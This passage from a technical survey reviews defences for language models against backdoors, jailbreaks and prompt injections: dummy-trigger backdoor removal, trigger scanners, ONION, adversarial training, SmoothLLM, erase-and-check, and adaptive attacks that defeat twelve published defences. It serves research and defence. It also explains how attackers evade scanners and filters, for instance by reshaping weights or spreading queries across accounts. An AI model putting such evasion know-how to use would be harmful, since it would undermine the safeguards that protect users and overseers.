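2. Fine-tune it again on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals.

The second step removes the dummy backdoor, and the unknown one mostly disappears with it. The whole procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. In the table, attack success is the share of requests the model did not refuse, out of 99 harmful requests that contained the unknown trigger. The ability score is GPT-4o's average rating, from 0 to 10, of the model's answers to ordinary prompts.

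| Model | Unknown trigger | Attack success before | After | Ability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random string | 83.8% | 1.0% | 5.30 | 5.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Style | 92.9% | 7.1% | 5.21 | 5.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Syntax | 77.8% | 2.0% | 5.04 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random string | 84.9% | 1.0% | 5.22 | 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Style | 87.9% | 3.0% | 5.05 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Syntax | 74.8% | 1.0% | 5.16 | 5.34 |
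| Mistral 7B | Random string | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.63 | 4.04 |
| Mistral 7B | Style | 86.9% | 1.0% | 4.58 | 4.04 |
| Mistral 7B | Syntax | 54.6% | 0.0% | 4.60 | 4.16 |

Llama and Qwen lost little or no ability, but Mistral's score fell by 10% to 13%. The figures come from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

The dummy trigger seems to be essential. When Iwahana and colleagues trained the poisoned Llama only on ordinary harmful requests paired with refusals, the style trigger still worked 87.9% of the time and the random string 57.6%. BEEAR, an earlier removal method, reduced the random string's success rate to 8.1%, but the model's ability score fell from 5.30 to 1.59. The style trigger still worked 58.6% of the time after BEEAR.

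The main weakness is that the defender has to guess what the backdoor does. Iwahana and colleagues tested a dummy backdoor that made the model begin its answers with an insult, whereas the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests. Removing the dummy lowered the unknown backdoor's success rate from 79.8% to 61.6% on Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% on Qwen, but did not change it on Mistral. A defender could implant several dummies with different aims, but they could not cover every way a generative model can misbehave. The study did not test an attacker who designs a backdoor to change the activations in an unusual way.

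### Recovering the trigger

A defender who worked out the trigger could test what it does and train the model to ignore it. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise training text. As Matsuoka describes it, the scanner gets the model to reproduce poisoned examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these strings by their effects on the model's output and attention.

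For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. On a harder task, where the backdoor made the model write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger for most of the six models tested.

The defender does not need a list of suspected triggers, but the trigger has to be a fairly fixed string that the model will reproduce. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor activated by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. A score that compared two models did make this text stand out.

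*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the suspect model's weights, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. A clean model's ranking also has a top token, so a defender still needs a way to tell whether that token's score is suspicious.

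The method failed against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker froze part of the model during training and then filled that part with other values, which reduced recovery to 0 out of 16. In the eight models filled with random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

### Deleting suspicious words from the input

A defender who can't inspect the model can still try to remove the trigger from each input. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, use GPT-2 to look for words that don't belong. If p_0 is the perplexity of the whole sentence and p_i its perplexity without word i, the word's suspicion score is

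f_i = p_0 − p_i

ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets as low as possible without hurting accuracy on clean text. The table shows this rule applied to two triggers from the previous section, with invented perplexities and a threshold of 50.

| Text | Deleted word | Perplexity without it | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop cf opens at nine on Sundays. (400) | cf | 80 | 320 |
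| | shop | 410 | −10 |
| | Sundays | 390 | 10 |
| When it is Sunday, the shop opens at nine. (60) | When | 65 | −5 |
| | shop | 150 | −90 |
| | Sunday | 75 | −15 |

ONION removes "cf", so the model receives the original sentence. In the second text, the trigger is the sentence structure, so every word fits and deleting any of them makes the text less fluent. The same is true when the trigger is a writing style. Even if ONION deleted a word, most of the structure or style would remain.

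On film reviews, ONION reduced the success of a rare-word backdoor in BERT from 100% to 38%. It deleted the trigger from 76% of the poisoned reviews, and the attack always succeeded on the rest. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point, although ONION deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean review.

A fixed trigger sentence is harder to remove because its words fit together and, as *RAP* (2021) points out, inserting a natural sentence hardly changes the text's perplexity. Attacks using such a trigger still succeeded against ONION 76% of the time on the same film reviews, and 94% of the time in Luong and Chen's tests on BERT.

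ONION does even worse against less visible triggers. In the GradSentry study, the Bible-style backdoor still worked 93% to 99% of the time after ONION. Liu and colleagues found that their emotional-tone trigger still succeeded at least 98% of the time on news topics. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) reports that ONION missed most poisoned inputs when the trigger preserved the sentence's syntax.

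ONION can also fail when the triggers are rare words. In the GradSentry study, it cut the attack's success rate to 6% on WebQA but left it above 91% on the other three datasets. It also lowered accuracy on clean questions by 8 to 25 points, probably because the rare words in a question are often the names the question is about.

Rewriting the whole input can disrupt triggers that survive word deletion. When Luong and Chen rewrote film reviews to fit a fixed grammatical template, the trigger sentence's success rate on BERT fell to 32%, but clean accuracy dropped to 82%, about 11 points below the undefended model's. Help Net Security reports that none of ONION, template rewriting, or translation into another language and back consistently stopped ProAttack.

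## Defences against altered inputs

A backdoor's trigger is fixed once training ends, but someone attacking a clean model can look for another input whenever one fails. A defence for a clean model therefore has to work on inputs that nobody has written yet.

### Training on the worst case

The most direct defence is to attack the model during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

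min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part of adversarial training takes an example x with label y and finds the change δ, no larger than ε, that raises the loss L the most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on these altered examples. Training alternates between the two because each update to the weights creates a new worst case.

For text, finding the worst-case input would require a search over token swaps, which is slow and may change the correct label. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds a perturbation δ to the embeddings. It repeatedly moves the embeddings a short distance along the gradient and pulls them back if they are further than ε from the original.

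In the two-dimensional example used earlier for HotFlip, "dull" has the embedding (1, 0), a loss of 3 and the gradient (2, 1). A step of length 0.5 along the gradient leads to (1.45, 0.22), where the loss is 3.92. No word has that embedding. The word nearest to "dull" is "slow", at a distance of 1.12, so training with ε = 0.5 would never reach a real substitution. Zhu and colleagues call their attack strictly stronger than one that edits text, but this is only true if ε is large enough for the perturbations to include those edits.

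An attack with K steps needs K forward and backward passes, while ordinary training needs one. The pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings can also compute the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation, so FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all K steps and then updates the model once.

On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the large version of RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8. In image recognition, by contrast, adversarial training has lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by as much as 10% to 15%. Zhu and colleagues aimed to improve performance on ordinary text, not security, and GLUE scores don't show whether a model resists TextFooler. The extra computation can also outweigh the benefit. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes a system for a logic task, reports the same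 score with FreeLB as with a consistency penalty that needed less computation. The system's later, larger model was trained without FreeLB.

### Training generative models to keep refusing

With a chat model, the defender knows what the attacker wants, which is a harmful answer ŷ in place of a refusal y. The inner search therefore looks for the δ that makes ŷ most probable, and training minimises

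−log f_θ(y | x + δ) + log f_θ(ŷ | x + δ)

The first term rewards the refusal and the second penalises the harmful answer. A model could do well on both by refusing everything, so developers usually add a third term that rewards normal answers to normal requests.

R2D2, an early method of this kind, finds δ by running GCG during training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAT, which perturbs the embeddings instead. R2D2 needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes to make one training example, while CAT needs ten of each. One update of a seven-billion-parameter model takes 3.2 seconds with CAT and 1,568 seconds with R2D2.

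The protection also worked against attacks made of real tokens. PAIR succeeded against the chat model Zephyr-7B 40% of the time after R2D2 training and 10% after CAT, though it still often worked on two other models trained with CAT. A variant called CAPO, which doesn't need ordinary conversations as training data, stopped every attack on Phi-3-mini by GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves fluent jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. Xhonneux and colleagues tested only 40 requests, so each attack's true success rate could be up to about 7%. Fine-tuning in the same way without any attacks gave no protection.

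Xhonneux and colleagues also found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The polite wording also got it to answer harmful requests. The model had apparently learned to refuse commands, because nearly all the harmful requests in its training data were commands. Standard benchmarks had missed the problem because developers measured general ability without the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message in normal use, and the model refused much less without it. CAT and CAPO caused far fewer such refusals, but they also involve a trade-off between robustness and ability. When the researchers varied CAPO's settings on the model Gemma, the results ranged from a robust model with no useful ability to one slightly more capable and less robust than the original.

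Latent adversarial training, mentioned earlier as a way to remove backdoors, adds δ to the model's activations. If f stands for the lower layers and g for the rest, the model computes g(f(x) + δ). Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, argue that activations represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so attacking them should do more to remove the unwanted behaviour. They perturbed four layers at once and also attacked the embeddings. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

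| Measure | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Training compute | – | 1 | 9 |

Plain refusal training provided most of the protection against GCG but seemed to make PAIR more effective. Adding the attacks to the training fixed this but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. In similar experiments on Llama 2, R2D2 used 6,558 times as much compute as plain refusal training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their automatic judge may exaggerate the success rates, since in some cases most of the responses it counted as successes may have been harmless. They also manually found some prompts that still got past the trained model.

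### Models that score text

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that output a score, such as search rankers and the reward models used in preference training. Studying these models avoids the need to judge whether an answer is harmful. An attack on a reward model, for example, succeeds if an edited version of an answer that people rejected scores higher than the answer they preferred.

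The table shows success rates against a reward model with three billion parameters. The masked-word attack takes replacement words from a masked language model, as BERT-Attack does. In the "added sentence" column, an attack succeeds if inserting an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer raises its score.

| Training | Character and word edits | HotFlip | Masked-word swaps | Added sentence | Accuracy on unaltered text |
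|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| HotFlip examples | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Added sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Perturbing the embeddings gave little protection here, unlike in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is the attacker's budget. An attack could try 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 in all. Tamber and colleagues show that smaller budgets make models look more robust than they are.

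Training against one type of attack often failed to protect against others. In rerankers, which reorder search results, training on added sentences almost eliminated attacks that add sentences but raised the success rate of the HotFlip attack from 97.9% to 100%. Training on a combination of attacks usually gave the most robust models, and it slightly improved the rerankers' normal performance, from 61.5 to 62.4.

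A robust reward model also helps in preference training, where the chat model itself tends to learn to produce answers that score higher than they deserve. Tamber and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model given combined training. At one setting, a judge model preferred the second version's answers in 46% of comparisons and the first version's in 40%, and the rest were ties.

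### Filtering and repairing the input

A defender who can't retrain the model can screen its inputs. A perplexity filter rejects any text that a language model finds too improbable. A 20-token request with an average loss of 3 per token has a perplexity of e³, or about 20. Adding a 20-token gibberish suffix with an average loss of 10 raises the overall average to 6.5 and the perplexity to 665, so the filter catches it easily. Adding the same suffix to a 400-token document that also has an average loss of 3 raises the perplexity only from 20 to 28, so the filter would have to score short stretches of text separately.

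*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) notes that perplexity filters are less effective against some attacks than others. AutoDAN, for example, gets past them because its prompts are fluent.

Another option is to repair the text. *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation* (McDermott, Yang and Mao, 2023) does this with BERT's original training task, predicting hidden words. The method hides each word in turn and ranks the words by how badly BERT predicts them. Starting with the worst-predicted word, it goes through BERT's top 50 predictions for that position and inserts the first one close enough in meaning to the existing word. It replaces at most three words.

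On news stories, this repair reversed 79% of successful TextFooler attacks and 69% of successful PWWS attacks. Of the unaltered stories that the classifier had labelled correctly, 98% were still labelled correctly after the repair. But McDermott and colleagues repaired the texts only after the attacks had finished. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so the classifier gets many of its texts wrong by only a small margin. The repairs failed mostly on texts that the classifier got wrong with more confidence. An attacker who knew about the repair step could keep altering a text until the classifier was that confident in the wrong label.

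### Voting over altered copies

Smoothing makes several randomly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and combines the results. Hauser and colleagues' defence, described earlier, uses eight copies with random word substitutions. Other methods for classifiers mask random words instead.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, applied the idea to jailbreaks after noticing that GCG suffixes are fragile. For some types of random edit, changing 10% of a suffix's characters cut its success rate below 1%. SmoothLLM works as follows:

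1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a share q of the characters in each at random.
2. Get the model's reply to every copy.
3. Check which replies comply with a harmful request, and take a majority vote.
4. Return one of the replies that agree with the majority.

Let α be the probability that a random copy defuses the attack. For odd N, the defence works with probability

Σ_{t > N/2} C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^{N−t}

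where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α is 0.8, this gives 94% with five copies and 99% with eleven. If α is only 0.4, five copies give 32%, which is worse than using one copy. Voting strengthens whichever outcome is already more likely.

Robey and colleagues calculate α by assuming that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. The guarantee depends on that assumption, which describes the suffixes they measured and may not hold for others. An attacker can look for suffixes that survive random edits. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM withstood versions of GCG adapted to it, but GCG is poorly suited to finding such suffixes.

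Attack prompts in plain language are harder to disrupt with character changes, because a model can understand text despite typos. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) says that character changes give only moderate protection against PAIR and can make ordinary requests unintelligible. It proposes altering the copies in ways that preserve their meaning instead. This usually requires a second language model, which adds computation and, as *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* points out, may itself need protection.

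### Checking every shortened version

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a defined set can succeed. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives one for a filter that detects harmful requests. The method, erase-and-check, covers attacks that append at most d tokens to a harmful request. It runs the filter on the full input and on the versions with the last 1, 2, … , d tokens removed, and rejects the input if the filter flags any of them.

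Suppose a filter should block questions about bananas, and an attacker adds three nonsense words to "Tell me about bananas". With d = 4 and one token per word, the method checks these five versions:

| Tokens removed | Text that the filter checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | Tell me about bananas vop lim dar |
| 1 | Tell me about bananas vop lim |
| 2 | Tell me about bananas vop |
| 3 | Tell me about bananas |
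| 4 | Tell me about |

The fourth version is the original question. If the filter flags that, the attack fails whatever the three words were. For any suffix s of at most d tokens, and for requests P drawn from some dataset, it follows that

share of P + s that erase-and-check flags ≥ share of P that the filter flags

The guarantee can therefore be no better than the filter's accuracy on unaltered requests, which was 92% for a filter based on Llama 2 and 100% for a fine-tuned DistilBERT, though the DistilBERT figure comes from only 120 requests. Without the certificate, 12 tokens chosen by GCG were enough to cut the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero.

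Checking more versions of a text raises the chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, independently each time, checking 21 versions would wrongly flag 19% of harmless requests. The actual rate with d = 20 was about 3% for Llama 2 and 2% for DistilBERT. The versions of a text are very similar, so the errors tend to coincide. Kumar and colleagues had also trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless requests.

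The computation needed grows quickly as the method covers more kinds of attack. If the extra tokens can be anywhere in the text, the method has to try every combination of tokens to remove. A 20-token input has 60,460 versions with up to six tokens removed. In tests, checking a request for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds even with the small DistilBERT filter. For inputs with suffixes, checking a random 30% of the shortened versions took under 0.03 seconds and still caught more than 90% of GCG attacks, but without a guarantee.

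### Certificates for synonyms, and why paraphrases escape them

Erase-and-check protects only against added tokens. Kumar and colleagues cite other work that certifies classifiers against word swaps from a fixed list of synonyms. Even a short text has far too many combinations of swaps to check one by one, so the proof has to cover them all at once.

Interval bounds can prove that no synonym substitution changes a prediction by tracking the range that each number inside the model could take. The toy classifier from the section on poisoning adds up one weight per word and labels a review negative if the sum is below zero. Suppose the weights of "dull" and its synonyms range from −3 to −0.5, and those of "clumsy" and its synonyms from −3 to 0.2. The sum for "dull clumsy" can then be at most −0.3, so no combination of synonyms changes the label. In a Transformer, the ranges pass through many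 layers. Simple bounds treat the numbers as if they varied independently, so the ranges widen at each layer and may eventually cover both labels even when no real text would change the prediction.

Randomised smoothing treats the model as a black box. It replaces every word with a random choice from that word's synonym list and takes a vote among the model's predictions on many such copies. If an attacker swaps a word for one with an identical list, the original and altered texts produce the same mix of copies, so the vote can't change. If the lists share only 80% of their words, one swap can shift the vote by at most 20 percentage points, and two swaps by at most 36 (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). A label with 90% of the votes would be safe against two swaps, while one with 75% would be safe against only one.

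Interval bounds give a definite answer but need the model's weights, and they work best on small networks. Smoothing works on a model of any size, but it must estimate the vote from many runs, so its guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99%. The model also has to work on texts full of random synonyms.

Neither method extends to free paraphrase, because both need an exact description of the permitted changes and nobody has one for "all texts that mean the same". A loose description would include texts that deserve a different label, and a model certified never to change its answer would be wrong on those. Synonym lists can cause the same problem. If a list pairs "funny" with "laughable", the certificate guarantees that swapping one for the other never changes the classifier's label, even where the labels should differ. Erase-and-check guarantees that a harmful request is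 caught only if the filter detects that request on its own, so an attacker can reword the request until the filter misses it.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most defences for chat models have no certificate, so their developers test them with known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that these tests are too easy. They tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

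Their search attack uses a language model to write an injection, submits it to the defended system, and records the result. A second model rates each attempt from 1 to 10. The first model then receives a selection of earlier attempts with their ratings and writes new ones, for up to 800 queries. For other defences, they used reinforcement learning, which updates the attacking model's weights. They also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people wrote injections by hand.

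| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
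| Protect AI | Separate model detects injections | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate model detects injections | 94% |
| Model Armor | Google's detection service | 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate model detects injections | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Above 80% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions taken | 95% |

The figures for the four detectors come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model. The Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. The MELON figure is for an attacker who had full knowledge of the method. An attacker without that knowledge still succeeded 76% of the time.

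The success rates of fixed attacks and the search differ most against the two prompting defences. Nasr and colleagues report rates as low as 1% with the fixed attacks of a standard benchmark, and above 95% with the search. These figures depend heavily on the underlying model. The next table gives the success rate of the fixed attack first, then that of the search.

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
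|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |

The 1% comes from Meta-SecAlign, which already resisted the fixed attack without an added defence. On Gemini and Llama, the prompting defences did little even against the fixed attack. GPT-5 Mini was the most resistant, but its 0% under the fixed attack was as misleading as the other low figures.

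The contestants did even better than the search, succeeding in 100% of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, compared with 69% for the search. This comparison favours the contestants because they were credited with a scenario if any one of them succeeded. The best individual contestant who tried every scenario succeeded in 75%.

### Making attacks expensive

Defenders can argue that real attackers don't have unlimited attempts. Nasr and colleagues deliberately test only whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. In their contest, only 0.9% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting at one of the model's settings. If attempts were independent, an attacker at that success rate would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but only a 4% chance in five. A service that suspends users after a few suspicious messages could therefore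 stop many attackers.

It can do so only if it recognises the failed attempts and can link them to one person. The search needed a median of between 13 and 110 queries to first succeed, depending on the model and defence, and an attacker could spread these over several accounts. For a prompt injection, the attacker could also practise on a private copy of the same product and send the victim only the version that worked. Practising on a different model is probably less useful, at least for optimised gibberish, which rarely transfers outside a model family.

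Defenders also combine several defences. Three independent filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%, but an attacker who optimises against all three at once makes them miss the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined, but they consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Detectors can also interfere with ordinary use. Gemini completed 74% of the benchmark's normal tasks without a defence, but only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard.

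"Plan-then-execute" systems limit what an injection can achieve by having the model decide which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't add a new action. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their tests because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. That exclusion is probably the best evidence for the defenders, although such systems can't handle tasks where the next action depends on what the email says.

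In 2026, Tamber and colleagues' combined training raised the average number of edits needed to fool their reward model from 98 to 276 for simple character and word edits, counting each failed attack as 512. For masked-word swaps, the average rose only from 49 to 83, and nearly all of those attacks still succeeded. Also in 2026, the AI agents in *Claudini* wrote better attack algorithms than the published ones they started from, so designing an attack for a particular defence may soon take much less human work.

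## Robustness scores across models and sizes

FreeLB raised RoBERTa's score on GLUE, but GLUE contains only ordinary text. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a counterpart that tests models on altered text.

### Building AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE covers five GLUE tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and three entailment tasks. Its test set has 4,978 examples from 14 sources. Five of the sources are word-level attacks, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger. Another five change or add sentences, including SCPN and a rule that appends "and true is true". The last four are sets of examples that people wrote or made from handwritten templates, including Adversarial NLI and Jia and Liang's distractors.

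Most of the machine-made examples had to pass three checks:

1. Wang and colleagues built each example against one of three models (BERT, RoBERTa and a RoBERTa ensemble) and kept it only if it also fooled the other two.
2. They discarded word-level examples that changed more than 15% of the words. For sentence-level attacks, they kept the examples most similar to the originals.
3. Five annotators labelled each remaining example. It stayed in if at least four agreed and their label matched the original one.

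According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators. That claim overstates the result, because most of the rejected examples never reached an annotator. Among the word-level film reviews, 61.5% failed to fool the other models and 16.0% changed too many words. The annotators rejected a further 12.0%, which was 53% of the reviews they saw. On the other four tasks, they rejected between 58% and 71% of the word-level examples they saw.

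The table gives average scores over the five tasks. SMART, like FreeLB, is a form of adversarial training.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 85.8 | 33.7 | 52.1 |
| ELECTRA (large) | 93.2 | 41.7 | 51.5 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.3 | 50.5 | 41.8 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.6 | 53.7 | 38.9 |
| T5 (large) | 90.4 | 56.8 | 33.6 |
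| ALBERT (largest) | 91.9 | 59.2 | 32.7 |
| DeBERTa (large) | 92.7 | 60.9 | 31.8 |

ELECTRA had the best score on ordinary text and the second-worst of the six plain models on AdvGLUE. FreeLB added only 0.3 points to RoBERTa's AdvGLUE score.

BERT classified 33% of the film reviews correctly, while random guessing would get about 50%. How the examples were selected explains much of this, since every machine-made example that passed the first check had fooled a BERT model. The BERT in the table came from a separate training run, but it probably shares many of that model's weaknesses. Selection explains ELECTRA's low score less easily, because Wang and colleagues did not use ELECTRA to choose the examples.

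The examples written by people were the hardest. DeBERTa got 74.9% of the typo examples right but only 22.8% of those from Adversarial NLI, where guessing would get 33%.

Later work has tested chat models on AdvGLUE. *DecodingTrust* (2023), which shares several authors with AdvGLUE, found GPT-4 more robust than GPT-3.5. These results aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the 2021 models were each trained on GLUE examples, while chat models answer from a prompt. As with Adversarial NLI, newer models may also have trained on the public part of AdvGLUE.

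PromptBench, a library for testing language models, includes attacks that alter the instruction but not the test items. For example, an attacker might misspell a word in "Decide whether this review is positive or negative" and use the altered instruction with every review. Because the reviews don't change, there is no dispute over whether their labels still apply, but an edit can garble the instruction. The usual measure is the relative drop in score. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the drop is 1 − 60/90, or 33%. In the original experiments, word-level edits lowered accuracy the most, and models from Flan-T5 to ChatGPT all lost accuracy.

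### Zero successes in seven attempts

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) used PromptBench in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, a paper for the RANLP conference, but describe attacks on the test items themselves. They report that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, while attacks on RoBERTa and Flan-T5 (a version of T5 trained to follow instructions) never succeeded. The experiment is too small and flawed to show that these two models have the "remarkable" resilience the paper claims.

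In a test by Gidatkar and colleagues, BERT classified 48 of 100 film-review texts correctly, and TextFooler flipped 45 of those 48. But 48% is about what guessing would achieve with two labels, and the large BERT in the AdvGLUE study got 93% on the same task. Gidatkar and colleagues name the standard pre-trained BERT and describe no fine-tuning, so their classifier had probably not been trained to classify sentiment. A classifier trained for its task is a better test. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), one BERT classifier started at 78.0% accuracy, and TextFooler succeeded on 66.7% of attempts, which reduced accuracy to 26.0%.

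BERT-Attack made only seven attempts on RoBERTa, because the model got 13 of its 20 inputs wrong before the attack. All seven failed, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%. Another table in the same paper gives RoBERTa's starting accuracy as 20% instead of 35%, which would mean only four attempts if there were again 20 inputs. Flan-T5 also had a starting accuracy of 35%.

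A classifier with low starting accuracy can still get a perfect robustness score. If it gives every input the same label, no edit can change its answer, so the attack success rate is zero. The paper's results don't rule out that RoBERTa behaved this way. The paper also assigns BERT to sentiment and RoBERTa to question answering, so their scores come from different tasks.

Gidatkar and colleagues also treat the 240 queries per attack on RoBERTa as a measure of the computation its defence needs. The attacker made those queries, and RoBERTa had no added defence.

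*From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reported a much larger test and found RoBERTa easy to fool. The test used 1,000 texts per dataset, with at least 100 altered versions of each text at every strength of edit. One RoBERTa classifier had 95.3% accuracy on the original texts. With the lightest rule-based edits, it classified 90.1% of the altered versions correctly on average, but it got every version right for only 35.5% of the texts. The 90.1% reflects accuracy when a user makes a random typo, while the 35.5% reflects accuracy against an attacker who can keep trying.

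Some of those errors may not be real errors. Chen and colleagues had people check the output of three ordinary attacks and found that only 20.0% to 31.5% of the examples were valid, so they give more weight to light edits, which are more likely to preserve the text's meaning.

### Model size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared models within the same family, which removes many of the differences between studies. They turned ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, into classifiers for six tasks, including spam detection and film review classification. They did the same with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for four of the tasks. The main attacks were GCG, with a ten-token suffix for each input, and BEAST, which builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time without using gradients.

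Larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed more robust on film reviews but not on spam.

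Refusing harmful requests was an exception, with each larger Qwen2.5 chat model resisting GCG better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues think this is because these models had been through safety training, and larger models learn more from each safety training example. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also tested Qwen2.5 chat models, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and describes its results as in line with earlier findings that size alone doesn't consistently improve robustness.

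Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current classifier, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation overall, because each round took more.

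Classifiers trained against GCG suffixes also resisted BEAST, but their protection depended on where the attacker placed the tokens. When the attacker inserted them 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the start, no model was reliably protected.

Attackers also benefit from more computation. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. At every model size they studied, doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the amount the attacker needed. For example, if the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the defender's, four times as much training would only double the computation needed for an attack.

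Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. They extrapolate from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters and assume that the defender knows the type of attack. They found that the defender fared worse when the attack was new.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models generate intermediate text before they answer, and a developer can let them generate more of it without retraining. In the OpenAI study *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether the extra text makes the company's own o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack.

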